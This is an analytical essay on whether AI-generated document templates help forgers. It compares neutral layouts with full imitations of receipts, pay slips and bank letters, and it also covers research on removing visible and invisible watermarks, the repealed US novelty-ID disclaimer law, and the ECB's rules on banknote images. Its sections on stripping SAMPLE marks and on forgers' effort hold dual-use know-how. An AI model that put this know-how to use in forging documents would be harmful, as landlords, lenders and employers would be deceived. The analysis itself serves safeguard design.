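A generic layout gives less protection against forged university certificates, because employers often don't know what the real ones look like. A recruiter who has never seen a degree from a particular foreign university may find a neutral layout with an invented crest and a signature as convincing as a perfect copy. An assistant would do better to leave the spaces for the university's name and crest visibly empty. A forger can still fill them with whatever the recruiter is likely to believe, so the recruiter's real protection is to ask the university whether the certificate is genuine.

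Court orders have a similar problem. A lawyer can contact the court, but a frightened debtor who has never received an order may respond to the wording alone, so a missing seal does little to protect them. An assistant that writes a demand for money, a deadline and a threat of enforcement into a realistic order has supplied the persuasive part, even if it leaves the top and bottom of the page blank.

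### Free-format documents

A generic layout can be enough to forge a small shop's receipt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* includes a receipt that the news site made with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The receipt lists food, drinks, tax and a total from "The Decoder Bar", a business named after the site. It didn't copy a real bar's design, and someone could have attached it to an expense claim without further changes.

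The site also had the model write a sick note for "Botti", its editorial bot, and reproduced an X user's examples of false bank transfers, university degrees and prescriptions. Nobody reported submitting any of these to an employer or insurer. The examples show what the model could draw, but not how often a recipient would accept the result.

A logo adds little to such a receipt, since many small businesses don't have one. The person handling an expense claim can check the sums and the shop, see whether the date fits the trip, or ask for the matching card payment, and none of these checks depends on the layout. If the assistant leaves the shop's name and the amounts blank, the forger can fill them in within a minute, as an honest shopkeeper would.

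More can go wrong in a pay slip than in a receipt. Gross pay minus tax and other deductions has to equal net pay, and the totals for the year have to agree with the earlier months. An assistant that gets these calculations right helps a forger more than one that supplies a logo, so leaving out the logo would hardly hinder the forger. But a small employer needs the calculations too, and omitting them would spoil the template. A lender can test a pay slip much better by comparing the net pay with the deposit in the applicant's bank account than by looking at the slip.

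A generic layout may make a sick note harder to forge, depending on whether doctors have to use a standard form. If they do, an employer can compare the note with others. If doctors can write on their own headed paper, the employer has nothing to compare it with, and a note from an invented practice in a plain typeface may look normal. The employer can ring the practice, but it may be unwilling to discuss a patient.

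The most useful details to leave out of a receipt may be shadows and creases, which have nothing to do with the issuer. The Decoder's receipt had both because it appeared in a photograph. A café owner doesn't need them, but they help a forger by suggesting that a paper original exists and that somebody received it with a meal. OnlyFake offered the same effect for passports, letting customers order a scan or a photograph of the document lying on a table. An assistant can give the café owner a clean, editable form and decline to produce a picture of a used one. Film crews and trainers might want the picture, but most people asking for a receipt layout would lose nothing. Declining would delay a forger by a few minutes at most, though, since anyone with a printer can make a paper original.

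For a neutral receipt layout, *a* and *b* in the earlier algebra are both close to 1, so the choice is whether to provide receipt layouts at all. Shops need them and blank ones are easy to find, so refusing would burden honest users and barely slow forgers.

There is little evidence on how often people forge these documents. The Australian survey covers pay slips but depends on people admitting to fraud. Wu and colleagues cite a figure from Entrust that digital forgeries made up 57.46% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024. Entrust sells identity verification, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. Its figure counts only fraud caught in its customers' identity checks, doesn't separate AI from ordinary image editing, and doesn't cover receipts or sick notes. The share could also rise without any increase in digital forgery if the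 company caught fewer physical fakes.

The document may not be the main part of an invoice fraud. Wu and colleagues summarise guidance from English accountants describing fraudsters who combine a supplier's compromised correspondence with changed payment instructions. Because the customer is expecting a bill from this supplier and the message appears to come from the right person, a generic invoice with the right amount might well be enough to deceive them.

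### One bank letter in three versions

Wu and colleagues argue that the harm from a false image depends not only on its realism but also on what the recipient is asked to do, how much authority the recipient gives the sender, how quickly the image spreads, and what checks come before the decision. For example, a perfect screenshot of a payment achieves nothing if an accounts department checks its transaction records before treating a bill as settled, but a clumsy one may succeed if it doesn't. The review proposes these factors as a way to choose safeguards but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

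A Dutch case shows how the sender's authority could matter. In June 2026 a Rotterdam court sentenced the director of a staffing agency for care workers to 18 months in prison, six of them suspended, over false diplomas and certificates, according to Drimble's *Veroordeling tot gevangenisstraf voor het feitelijk leidinggeven aan het voorhanden hebben* (2026). A care home that hires through an agency may well leave diploma checks to the agency. If so, the quality of the seal hardly matters, because nobody at the care home examines it.

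The balance letter can be compared in the same way. Suppose an assistant could produce it in three versions. The full imitation has the bank's logo, colours and address block, and a signature. The neutral layout has the same text in the same order, with an empty logo box, a blank for the bank's name and no signature. The plain text consists only of the sentences the letter should contain, with no page design. A prospective tenant fills in a false balance and sends the result to a landlord. These are the likely outcomes, judging by what each check can reveal:

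| What the landlord does | Full imitation | Neutral layout, filled in | Plain text, sent as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at a scan without knowing the bank's letters | Probably accepts it | May accept it | Probably asks for a proper letter |
| Compares it with a genuine letter from the bank | May accept it | Probably rejects it | Rejects it |
| Rings the bank on a number found independently, and the bank confirms balances | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
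| Gets the balance from the bank through open banking | Doesn't need the letter | Doesn't need the letter | Doesn't need the letter |

The choice of version matters only in the top two rows. Even there, the forger can improve the neutral layout or the plain text before sending it. Some invented figures, in line with the earlier example, show what that might involve. Filling in a finished template takes 10 minutes. Making a template in the bank's own design takes 50 minutes from an empty page, 40 from the plain text and 25 from the neutral layout. Landlords accept 40 in 100 letters in the bank's design and 20 in 100 in the neutral one. The expected work is then

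work = time to make the template + (10 × number of accepted letters ÷ chance of acceptance).

| What the forger starts with | Minutes for 1 accepted letter | Minutes for 10 accepted letters |
|---|---|---|
| Full imitation | 25 | 250 |
| Neutral layout, sent without the bank's design | 50 | 500 |
| Neutral layout, rebuilt in the bank's design | 50 | 275 |
| Plain text, rebuilt in the bank's design | 65 | 290 |
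| Nothing | 75 | 300 |

Compared with starting from nothing, a full imitation saves the forger 50 minutes, a neutral layout 25 and plain text 10. A tenant who wants one flat would notice the extra 25 minutes needed with a neutral layout instead of a full imitation. Someone who needs ten accepted letters has to spend at least 250 minutes whatever the assistant does, and the neutral layout adds only 25 minutes to that total. On these figures, a neutral layout mostly discourages people who forge a document once.

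The result depends on what landlords know. If they have never seen the bank's letters and accept the neutral version as often as the imitation, the forger can send the neutral version unchanged and needs only 25 minutes for one success. The neutral layout then helps a forger as much as the full imitation does, and the bank letter is no different from a café receipt. If every landlord checks effectively with the bank, none of the three versions will be accepted.

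An assistant doesn't know which landlord will receive the letter, so it has to judge roughly from the type of document how carefully somebody will check it. The Decoder expects the most trouble where organisations make only cursory checks, such as on small compensation claims, rental payment histories and first-stage job applications. It also points out that more forgeries can get through even if reviewers are as good at spotting them as before. If reviewers catch 95% of forgeries, 5 get through when people submit 100, and 50 when they submit 1,000. A template that makes forgery quicker can therefore do harm without making any single document more convincing.

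## How easily can a SAMPLE mark be removed?

An assistant can deliver a bank letter marked SAMPLE as a word-processor file or as an image, and the mark may look the same in both. A forger can usually delete it from the word-processor file within seconds, but removing it from the image means repairing the part of the page it covers. A forger who only wants the wording can retype the letter from either version.

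### Editable files and retyped text

In an editable file, the SAMPLE mark is usually stored as a separate object from the text, so anyone who deletes it has the complete letter. Making the mark larger or darker doesn't help, because it is just as quick to delete.

Retyping a sample letter gets rid of the mark even when the mark is part of a picture. Honest users must be able to read the letter to learn from it, and anyone who can read it can type it. A 200-word balance letter would take about five minutes at 40 words a minute. The forger loses the layout, but an issuer-neutral layout is easy to replace. Retyping doesn't help with a passport, because its value to a forger is in the design.

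The café owner from the earlier example needs a receipt she can fill in, so she will want an editable file, where the SAMPLE mark is easiest to remove. The mark would be harder to remove from a picture, but she would have to rebuild the receipt before she could use it.

### What a merged mark does to the page

A picture has only one value for each pixel, so a mark that is part of the picture mixes with whatever was there before. Leng, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Interference and Recovering Content Imaginatively for Visible Watermark Removal*, describe the mixture with a simple formula:

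seen = (1 − opacity) × original + opacity × mark.

*Opacity* is how much the mark hides what is under it, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully covering). Pixel values in a greyscale picture run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If a mid-grey mark has a value of 128 and an opacity of 0.3, white paper under it becomes 0.7 × 255 + 0.3 × 128, or about 217, and black text becomes 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 128, or about 38. The paper is now light grey and the text is still nearly black, so they are easy to tell apart.

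| Opacity of the mid-grey mark | White paper becomes | Black text becomes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 | 0 | 255 |
| 0.3 | 217 | 38 | 179 |
| 0.7 | 166 | 90 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 134 | 122 | 12 |
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 0 |

At an opacity of 0.95, a person would struggle to read the text, but software can still tell 134 from 122 if the values are exact. Scanning and file compression often shift pixel values by a few levels. Calculating the original value from the visible one multiplies any such error by 1 ÷ (1 − opacity), so an error of 3 levels grows to about 4 at an opacity of 0.3, and to 60 at 0.95.

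At an opacity of 1, the original drops out of the formula. Removing the mark then means *inpainting*, or filling in the hidden part of the image with plausible content. This is easy on blank paper, since the pixels around the mark are white and the hidden ones almost certainly were too. A hidden word is harder to restore from the pixels alone, but it can often be inferred from the rest of the sentence, and standard wording is available in published samples. The forger can also use any content that the landlord will accept, even if it doesn't match the original.

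Leng and colleagues built a remover that combines both approaches. One part works from the faint remains of the picture under the mark, another fills the area in from its surroundings, and the program then merges the two results. They tested it on 1,045 photographs with logos of varying opacity. Their main measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a restored picture with the original in decibels (dB):

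PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ typical error per pixel).

A score of 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 26 levels, and 40 dB to about 2.6. The remover scored 43.2 dB on marks with an opacity below 0.4, 42.5 dB between 0.4 and 0.7, and 41.4 dB above that. Its score was therefore less than 2 dB lower on the heaviest marks than on the faintest. Three older removers did worse on the faintest marks than on the heaviest, perhaps because faint marks are harder to locate.

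Inpainting alone did much worse. A program that was given the exact position of each mark, but did not use anything showing through it, scored between 31.6 and 33.4 dB. It also added windows to a building, and the equivalent mistake on a bank letter would be an invented letter or digit.

The scores overstate how good the repairs were because they cover the whole picture, including the parts the logo never touched. The test pictures were also small photographs. A letter has fine, sharp characters that a slight error can spoil, but also far more blank space than most photographs.

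### How removal improved

A visible mark is easier to remove automatically when it appears on many images. Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2017), in *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks*, called automatic removal from a single image "extremely challenging". But picture agencies put the same mark on thousands of images. Because the images in such a collection share the mark, the researchers' algorithm could work out its pattern and opacity, then reverse the blending to recover the pictures underneath.

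Dekel and colleagues concluded that designers should protect marks against removal from whole collections as well as from single images. Roberts (2017) reported in *Google research questions the effectiveness of visual watermarks* that the remedy was to make subtle random changes to the mark in each image. An AI assistant could easily do this. If it stamps an identical SAMPLE on every page, it produces the kind of collection that the algorithm needs to remove the mark.

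However, random changes to the mark only protect against removers that need a collection of marked images. *Blind Visual Motif Removal From a Single Image* (Hertz, 2019) described a method that worked on one picture and didn't need a user to point out the mark.

Research on documents started a little later, mostly for the harmless purpose of clearing away stamps and watermarks that interfere with software that reads scanned pages. In *DE-GAN*, Souibgui and Kessentini (2020) created 1,000 pairs of page images, each with a clean page and the same page under dense marks. The marks varied in wording, size, colour, font, opacity and position, and some made the text unreadable to the naked eye.

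DE-GAN trains two neural networks together. One cleans the page, and the other learns to distinguish cleaned pages from truly clean ones, which pushes the first to produce more convincing results. An additional penalty discourages changes to the text. After training on 800 of the artificial documents, the system scored 41.0 dB on the other 200. On a real invoice, it left tiny pieces of the mark behind.

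Yang, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *DocDiff*, made the test harder by using marks with opacities between 0.7 and 0.95, and also included the red seals common on Chinese documents. Their program first makes a rough clean copy of the page, then sharpens the edges of the letters, where blur harms legibility most. On 20 small pieces of documents, half with watermarks and half with seals, text-recognition software misread 28.7% of the characters before cleaning and 1.8% after.

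The 1.8% figure comes from a very small sample, and it measures whether software could read the text, not whether a landlord would notice the repair. DocDiff can also get characters wrong. In a related test on blurred pages, it turned "Therefore" into "Therofore". A forger would have to proofread the cleaned letter, but that takes only a minute or two per page.

Yang and colleagues also ran DE-GAN on their own marked pages, where it scored 24.1 dB, compared with 30.9 dB for the faster version of DocDiff. They attribute this to colour, since DE-GAN was designed for greyscale images and their marks came in many colours. A high score on one set of marks is therefore weak evidence of how well a program will remove another set. Relying on an unusual colour for protection would still be risky, because DocDiff could handle coloured marks within three years of DE-GAN.

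Opacity and colour together also affect how hard a mark is to remove. Anvari and Athitsos (2022) report in *A Survey on Deep Learning Based Document Image Enhancement* that removal is harder when the mark is dense, or at least as dark as the text. The blending formula explains why. A solid grey mark over black text hides the letters, but its outline is clear, so a remover can locate the area to repair. Where a solid black mark crosses black text, the strokes run together, and the remover can't easily separate the letters from the mark.

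### Marks placed where repair is hardest

All of these removers benefit when somebody places a mark without regard to what is underneath. *Beyond Invisibility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents HARVIM, a method that protects artists' pictures by finding the position and shape that make a visible mark hardest to remove.

HARVIM alternates between two calculations. One treats the area under the mark as missing and reconstructs it as well as possible. The other changes the mark so that the next reconstruction will be less like the original. The method is looking for the mark that gives the lowest value of

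similarity between reconstruction and original + penalty for the mark's size.

Without the penalty, the best mark would cover the whole picture. A small generative model also keeps the mark readable, as a single digit or a pair of initials. On photographs of faces, HARVIM often put the mark along the edge between the hair and the background. On other photographs, it put the mark in places such as leafy backgrounds, where there is a lot of detail to get wrong.

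The researchers compared these learned marks with random ones on 100 faces, 100 everyday photographs and 10 cartoons. They measured, in decibels, how much closer removal brought each picture to the original, so a smaller gain means better protection. Both removers in the table were given the mark's exact location. One used the same generative model as HARVIM, and the other was an independent inpainting program.

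| Pictures and mark | Remover | Gain with a random mark | Gain with a learned mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, digit | Same model as HARVIM | 13.0 dB | 7.6 dB |
| Faces, digit | Independent | 13.5 dB | 11.6 dB |
| Faces, initials "NJ" | Independent | 10.3 dB | 10.0 dB |
| Everyday photographs, digit | Independent | 9.6 dB | 8.6 dB |
| Cartoons, digit | Independent | 4.8 dB | 3.0 dB |

The large drop from 13.0 to 7.6 dB is the least useful result for predicting what a forger could do, because HARVIM had in effect tuned its marks against that remover's model. Against the independent program, the learned digit reduced the gain on faces by only 1.9 dB, to 11.6 dB. Removal still eliminated about 93% of the squared error that the mark had caused, compared with about 96% for a random mark. For the initials "NJ", the difference was smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

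Two other removers, which had to find the marks themselves, failed almost completely and left the marks in the pictures. Liu and colleagues suspect that the learned marks looked too different from those in the removers' training data. Their failure matters to someone who wants to strip marks from thousands of pictures unattended, but much less to a person with one bank letter, who can see where the mark is.

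Liu and colleagues tested pictures, not forms, so any conclusion about forms is an inference. A passport page or banknote has fine patterns everywhere, and a well-placed mark could hide detail that is hard to recreate. A plain letter is mostly white paper, and its most detailed area is the text, which a forger can retype. Careful placement would therefore probably protect a letter less than it protects a photograph.

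Visible marks do have the advantage of durability, wherever they are placed. Liu and colleagues found that theirs stayed readable after heavy compression and blurring, so the word SAMPLE should still be legible after somebody forwards a marked letter several times or takes a screenshot of it. A merged mark can therefore keep a sample from being mistaken for a genuine document, even if it does little to stop a forger.

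### General image-editing models

Few forgers would train their own removal program when they could use a general image-editing model. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested such models on images with invisible marks, which people can't see but software can detect. The general models beat a specialised remover, and the larger, more advanced ones did best. The researchers then ran a more advanced model on a sample of the images on which one model had failed. With the two models' results combined, the detection rate fell to 6%.

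That success rate is for removing invisible marks, not the word SAMPLE. An invisible mark is spread thinly over the image, so a slight change almost everywhere can destroy it. A visible mark changes fewer pixels but changes them much more, and the model has to replace them convincingly. It may also alter text it should have left alone, such as a digit in the balance.

Still, these models are designed to replace parts of a picture, and a forger can run some of them without any company's moderation. DocDiff could already make heavily marked text readable in 2023. For a plain letter, a developer should probably assume that an ordinary user can remove a merged mark within a few minutes, and not rely on it lasting longer.

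### Can the recipient's software find a mark?

A forger may also forget to remove a mark, or remove it badly. Anyone who looks at the page would notice a large SAMPLE, but in many organisations software handles a document before anyone sees it.

Krubiński, Matcovici and colleagues (2024) created K-Watermark, a test set for software that finds and reads such marks, in *Watermark Text Pattern Spotting in Document Images*. They point out that compliance checks need to detect and read this text because a valid document should have either no watermark text or only the expected kind.

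The set contains 65,447 page images. The researchers first studied marks on real documents and found that they usually repeat one word in a grid and are very faint. They then added similar marks to clean pages, at opacities from 0.1 to 0.6, mostly near the lower end. When five people tried to tell 100 of these pages from 100 real ones, they did about as well as guessing. Marks in everyday use are therefore much fainter than those in the DocDiff tests, which should make them easier to remove.

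Existing programs for finding text in images did poorly on these pages. They scored between 15 and 42 out of 100 for average precision, which reflects both missed marks and false alarms, even though the test was lenient about position. Four of them reached 82 to 95 after further training on K-Watermark, and the researchers' own program scored 96. The researchers' program read the marks with a character accuracy of 0.79, which would mean about one wrong letter in the word SAMPLE, so a lender's software would have to accept near matches.

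These results suggest that a lender shouldn't expect ordinary scanning software to catch a leftover mark. Software trained to find such marks probably would, but the test pages averaged about 72 marks each, and the program might do better or worse with one large word across the page. An assistant can make detection easier by always using the same plain word. It can still vary the word's position and angle from page to page, as Dekel and colleagues' findings suggest it should, because the program in K-Watermark coped well with different angles.

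No such software can find a mark that has been completely removed, so the recipient would need some other sign that the page was once a sample.

### Invisible marks and signed metadata

One possible sign is an invisible mark in the same image. Another is *signed metadata*, a record of the file's origin that is stored with the file and digitally signed so that nobody can change it unnoticed. If the forger retyped the letter to remove SAMPLE, both are gone, because the new file wasn't made from the old one. If the forger repaired only the area under the word, an invisible mark may survive in the rest of the picture.

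A SAMPLE mark is unlikely to survive if a model redraws the whole page. *Vanishing Watermarks* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three schemes for putting invisible marks on photographs, using 500 images. The software read nearly all the marks correctly at first, and between 88% and 98% after ordinary compression, cropping or added noise. After an image generator redrew the photographs with almost no visible change, the figures for the three schemes fell to 7.4%, 12.8% and 24.5%. A method that deliberately attacked the marks reduced the figures to between 0% and 1.6%.

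The exact numbers are hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues describe the 7.4% as the share of individual bits that the software read correctly, but guessing would get about half of them right, so it may be the share of complete messages. The general conclusion is more secure, since the tests of off-the-shelf models also found that redrawing an image destroys most invisible marks.

Removing a mark can leave detectable traces. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) examined six methods of removing invisible marks and trained a detector for each. The detectors recognised at least 99% of the processed images, with a target of no more than 1% false alarms. In a separate test of 750 images from five of the methods, only one had lost its mark, stayed close to the original and escaped detection.

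This is encouraging for recipients, but each detector had been trained on examples of the method it was looking for, and the researchers don't claim that it would recognise an unfamiliar one. They also altered one method's output so that a detector that wasn't retrained missed 99.97% of the images, although a newly trained detector caught them. The images were photographs, artworks and AI-generated pictures, so the results may not apply to a bank letter whose SAMPLE mark has been removed.

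Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when forgeries are rare. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 letters, 50 of which are samples with the mark removed. A detector this accurate would flag nearly all of those, along with about 100 honest letters. About two-thirds of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong, and the lender would still have to ring the bank to find out which.

Signed metadata is easier to lose than an invisible mark, because a screenshot or printout copies only what is on the page. The signature prevents somebody from changing the metadata but not from removing it, and a letter without signed metadata isn't suspicious as long as most genuine letters have none either.

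Signatures are more useful when they come from the issuer. If a bank signed all its real letters, a landlord could insist on a valid signature, and a forger couldn't make one by cleaning up a sample. An assistant's signed record can help someone trace the original file, but it can't make a stripped copy look false.

### Which marks take the most work to remove?

None of these experiments measured how long a person takes to remove SAMPLE from a letter, so the following order, from least work to most, is a judgement based on the blending formula and the test results.

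| Design of the mark | What makes removal difficult | Likely removal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice above or below the text | Nothing, as the forger can leave it out | Seconds |
| Separate object in an editable file, whatever its size | Nothing | Seconds |
| Merged mark over blank paper | Very little, since the hidden part is white | Very low |
| Faint merged mark over text, the same on every page | Little, since the text shows through and the pattern repeats | Low |
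| Dense merged mark over text, in the colour of the text and different on each page | Strokes of the mark and the letters run together | Moderate for a picture, but limited by the time needed to retype the page |
| Solid merged mark over a finely detailed design | The detail is gone and hard to invent | High |

Size alone doesn't move a mark far up this order. The European Central Bank's rule that "specimen" must stretch across most of a banknote image works because the letters cover intricate printing. A word of the same size across a receipt would mostly cover white paper. Larger and denser marks also make the page harder for honest people to read.

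The limit in the row on dense marks applies to any page that a forger can rebuild:

effective removal cost = the smaller of (time to remove the mark, time to rebuild the page without it).

Suppose a forger could retype a neutral bank letter and lay it out again in 10 minutes. A SAMPLE mark that takes 2 minutes to remove would delay the forger by 2 minutes, but one that takes 30 minutes would delay them by only 10, because they would retype the letter instead of editing the image.

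A strong SAMPLE mark is more useful on a passport than on a letterhead, because rebuilding a passport design by hand can take days, unless a ready-made template is for sale. A central bank needs a strong mark because it has to show the public what its notes look like and do so safely, but an assistant can usually leave out the real design.

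## What happened when the law relied on specimen marks and disclaimers?

From the end of 1982 until March 2001, American law required the sellers of some private identity cards to print a disclaimer across both sides. One seller printed the disclaimer on a plastic pouch instead and mailed the card inside it, so his customers only had to remove the pouch to get an unmarked card.

The rules for pictures of euro banknotes are a useful comparison because they also require a word across the image and restrict the rest of the image too.

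### The American disclaimer

The disclaimer came from the U.S. *False Identification Crime Control Act of 1982*. According to the Department of Justice's *False Identification*, the Act resulted from ten years of legislative work and grew out of a study of criminals' use of false identification in the mid-1970s. It added two sections to the federal criminal code. Section 1028 made it a crime to produce false identity documents or equipment intended for making them. Section 1738 dealt with private identity cards that showed a person's age or date of birth.

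Anyone in the business of selling such cards by post or across state lines had to make sure they carried the words NOT A GOVERNMENT DOCUMENT, printed "clearly and indelibly" and diagonally across the front and back, in capitals of at least 12-point type. A seller who knowingly sent out cards without these words faced up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $1,000. Under section 1028, producing a false driving licence could bring five years in prison and a $25,000 fine.

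Capitals in 12-point type are about 3 mm high, which is 5% or 6% of the height of a driving licence. Section 1738 set no minimum length for the words and did not limit how closely the rest of the card could resemble a real one.

### What the Senate investigators found

By the late 1990s people were selling identity cards online. In December 1999 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began a five-month investigation, partly because an email had offered one of its investigators a counterfeit driving licence. Its report, *Phony Identification and Credentials via the Internet* (2002), describes how the staff found about 60 websites through search engines, links and message boards. They reviewed about 15 closely, choosing them for the type and quality of the documents, the sales methods and the location of the business. They placed seven orders under an assumed name, issued 11 subpoenas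 and interviewed more than 40 witnesses.

Five of the seven orders were for finished documents, and only one arrived, a false Oklahoma driving licence that cost $100. One of the sellers who sent nothing admitted that he was simply taking his customers' money. The other two were for templates, and both arrived. Seven orders are too few to show how reliable the trade was, but templates were easier to supply because a seller could send every customer the same file without making or posting anything.

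The Oklahoma licence came from Robert Sek, who ran a site called The ID Shop. It was sealed in a laminated pouch marked "not a government document" in red on both sides, but a customer could quickly remove the card undamaged. The only disclaimer on the card itself was a notice describing it as a novelty, in roughly 2-point type, a sixth of the legal minimum. Sek placed the notice where it looked like the standard conditions on the back of a genuine card. He also made customers sign a promise not to tamper with the product. Law enforcement estimated that he took 21,000 orders, worth $1 million, in about three months.

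On a strict reading, the pouch didn't satisfy section 1738, which required the words to appear on the document itself. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that removable and illegible disclaimers broke the law, and that virtually none of the documents it examined met the standard. But it found no prosecutions under the section, perhaps because the offence was only a misdemeanour. Sellers could use the law's wording to look respectable without printing a mark that would have spoiled the product.

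The case is good evidence of how a rule fails when nobody enforces it. The investigators hardly ever saw an indelible 12-point disclaimer, so the case is weak evidence of how well one would have worked. They also concentrated on sites that promised convincing replicas and left aside obvious jokes such as a "Backseat Driver's License", so we can't tell from their sample what share of all novelty cards people misused.

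The notices on the websites had little effect on buyers. Many sites described their products as being for novelty or educational use, and some made visitors accept a disclaimer before entering. Thomas Seitz, who was convicted after using false documents from the Internet, testified that such notices "did not deter my actions in any way". Many visitors may have been looking for fakes from the start. Records from one site show that nearly 36% of its visitors had found it by searching with the word "fake", and fewer than 0.2% with the word "novelty".

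Seitz used a false birth certificate to get a real state identity card, and then committed bank fraud. Even an indelible disclaimer on the certificate would not have warned the bank, which had only the card to look at. The disclaimer could have helped only if the official who accepted the certificate had read it.

Recipients often don't read that carefully. David Myers, who coordinated Florida's work on identity fraud, told the senators that in hundreds of cases his office had found the word "novelty" somewhere on the card, sometimes so small that it took a magnifying glass to read. In separate tests, government investigators posing as armed police got past security at 21 sensitive sites, including CIA headquarters and several airports, with home-made credentials that looked little like real ones. The guards missed the wrong design, so they would probably have missed a disclaimer in small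 print too.

### From disclaimers to templates

Congress repealed section 1738 in the *Internet False Identification Prevention Act of 2000*, which became law that December and took effect 90 days later. Senator Feinstein (2000), in a statement of the same title, called the disclaimer a loophole that let manufacturers escape liability even though buyers could easily remove the disclaimer.

The loophole was probably smaller than that, and the disclaimer seems to have made sales look legal more than it protected sellers from prosecution. The subcommittee itself thought that calling a card a novelty was unlikely to succeed as a defence. Investigators had pursued at least two sellers who used disclaimers, and one of them, Josh Dansereau, received probation after pleading guilty under a Florida law.

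Even so, repeal made some sense. If Congress had kept the rule and raised the penalty instead, sellers could still have argued that the right phrase made an imitation lawful. The new Act defined a false identification document mainly by its appearance, as a document of a kind people use for identification that appears to come from a government but was not issued by one.

The subcommittee had found it unclear whether the old law covered computer templates, by then the usual way of making false identity documents. The Act also added "template, computer file, computer disc" to the list of document-making implements, and extended the meaning of "transfer" to include putting such a file online for others.

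The Senate's bill would have gone further, making it an offence to knowingly produce or transfer a tool designed for making false identity documents, whatever the maker intended. The Congressional Record's report of the House debate (2000), which shares the Act's title, shows that the House deleted this offence. Representative McCollum said his amendment met concerns from "the intellectual property community". Prosecutors in template cases therefore still have to prove intent.

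Congress last amended section 1028 in 2006. As it now stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, its main rules on making and holding false documents are these, provided the case has a federal connection such as interstate commerce:

| Conduct | What the prosecutor has to prove | Usual maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a false driving licence or birth certificate | That the person did so knowingly and without lawful authority | 15 years |
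| Producing, transferring or possessing a template | That the person intended it for making false identity documents | 15 years |
| Possessing five or more false identity documents | That the person intended to use or transfer them unlawfully | 5 years |

The subcommittee's report overstated the change by calling it a felony merely to possess a document that resembles government identification. The law generally covers possession only when the person has an unlawful purpose or the document appears to come from the United States government.

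Section 1028 no longer mentions disclaimers, but a mark could still matter as evidence. A passport page with SPECIMEN printed solidly across it arguably doesn't appear to be government-issued. On a template, the mark might suggest that the maker meant it for teaching. A court could also consider how the maker advertised the template and how easily the mark came off, so the mark alone wouldn't decide the case.

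The section doesn't apply to most of the documents that people ask assistants for. Its definition of a false identification document covers only documents that people use for identification and that appear to come from a government or an international organisation. A bank letter or a café receipt meets neither condition, although someone who uses a forged one to get money may break other laws.

### The rules for pictures of banknotes

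The ECB treats reproductions of euro notes as unlawful unless they meet its conditions or a central bank grants an exemption. The ban on making, possessing and distributing them applies to everyone, not only businesses. It also covers altered designs that still give the general impression of a euro note, so changing a few letters or symbols doesn't avoid it.

For a digital image of a whole note, the word SPECIMEN has to be opaque, which means that nothing shows through for software to recover. Because the rule sets the word's size in proportion to the picture, its share of the picture stays the same at any scale. The smallest box that the word can occupy is

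0.75 × length × 0.15 × width = 0.1125 × area of the picture,

or 11.25%. A €50 note measures 140 by 77 mm, according to the ECB's *FAQ on reproduction rules for euro banknotes*. On a full-size picture of it, the word must be at least 105 mm long and about 11.6 mm high, nearly four times the height of the capitals in the American disclaimer.

The letters hide less than the box around them, which includes the gaps between and inside the letters, so a picture that only just meets the rule still shows almost nine-tenths of the note. The word alone would leave a forger a good deal to copy, and the limit of 72 dots per inch (dpi) applies to all of it.

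### Why low resolution helps after the word has gone

At 72 dpi each pixel covers a square about 0.35 mm wide. If several thin lines cross that square, the file stores only their average colour. The picture has this many pixels at full size:

| Document | At 72 dpi | At 300 dpi |
|---|---|---|
| €50 note, 140 × 77 mm | 397 × 218 | 1,654 × 909 |
| A4 page, 210 × 297 mm | 595 × 842 | 2,480 × 3,508 |

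The 300 dpi version has about 17 times as many pixels as the smaller one. Painting out SPECIMEN on the smaller version doesn't bring back the fine lines, so a full-size print of it will look soft or blocky next to a real note.

A bank letter loses less at low resolution. On an A4 page at 72 dpi, a lowercase x in 10-point text is about 5 pixels high. Text that size looks rough in print but is readable on a screen, so a forger can still retype it. Low resolution protects a finely drawn seal or a patterned background much better than wording or a simple logo.

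Image-enlarging models weaken the protection by adding plausible detail. According to Wu and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts reference images and produces pictures at up to 4K resolution, roughly 4,000 pixels across. Redrawing the 397-pixel picture of a €50 note at that width would take about ten times as many pixels in each direction, so the model would have to make up about 99 of every 100 pixels.

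The result might look sharp, but the model would have to guess at lines missing from the file unless it had learned them from better pictures. With a letter, the model mainly has to recognise ordinary characters and simple shapes, and the forger can correct its mistakes. Low resolution will therefore probably remain a real obstacle for intricate designs but become a minor one for letterheads.

Besides the picture rules, the ECB relies on technology that stops scanners, printers and image software from copying protected notes. A group of more than 35 central banks and printing authorities develops this technology, and manufacturers have adopted it voluntarily, but bank letters have no comparable protection.

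Businesses that need more detail can ask the ECB for pictures at 300 dpi, but only for making physical reproductions. They must explain their legitimate interest and sign a confidentiality declaration, and the pictures are still marked "specimen". The ECB can meet an honest need for realistic pictures this way because, unlike most AI assistants, it knows who is asking.

### Size and one-sided copies

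Physical copies don't need the word at all. The main protection is their size:

| Copy of a €50 note | Largest small version | Smallest large version |
|---|---|---|
| One side only | 105 × 57.75 mm (75% of each dimension) | 175 × 96.25 mm (125%) |
| Both sides | 70 × 38.5 mm (50%) | 280 × 154 mm (200%) |

The limits are stricter for two-sided copies, presumably because anyone who turns over a one-sided copy can see that the back is blank. The ECB also allows copies of less than a third of one side, and copies on material that looks and feels clearly different from banknote paper. Someone who handles cash every day can notice the wrong size or a blank back without reading anything.

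These limits protect the person who receives the printed copy, but anyone with the file can print it at another size. They also have no obvious equivalent for a bank letter sent by email, because a landlord can't tell from a screen whether a paper original existed or how large it was.

The ECB's rules state that there is "no risk" of the public mistaking a compliant copy for a genuine banknote. This is a legal presumption, not a test result, so the rules are better evidence of how to design a restriction than of how many counterfeits it prevents.

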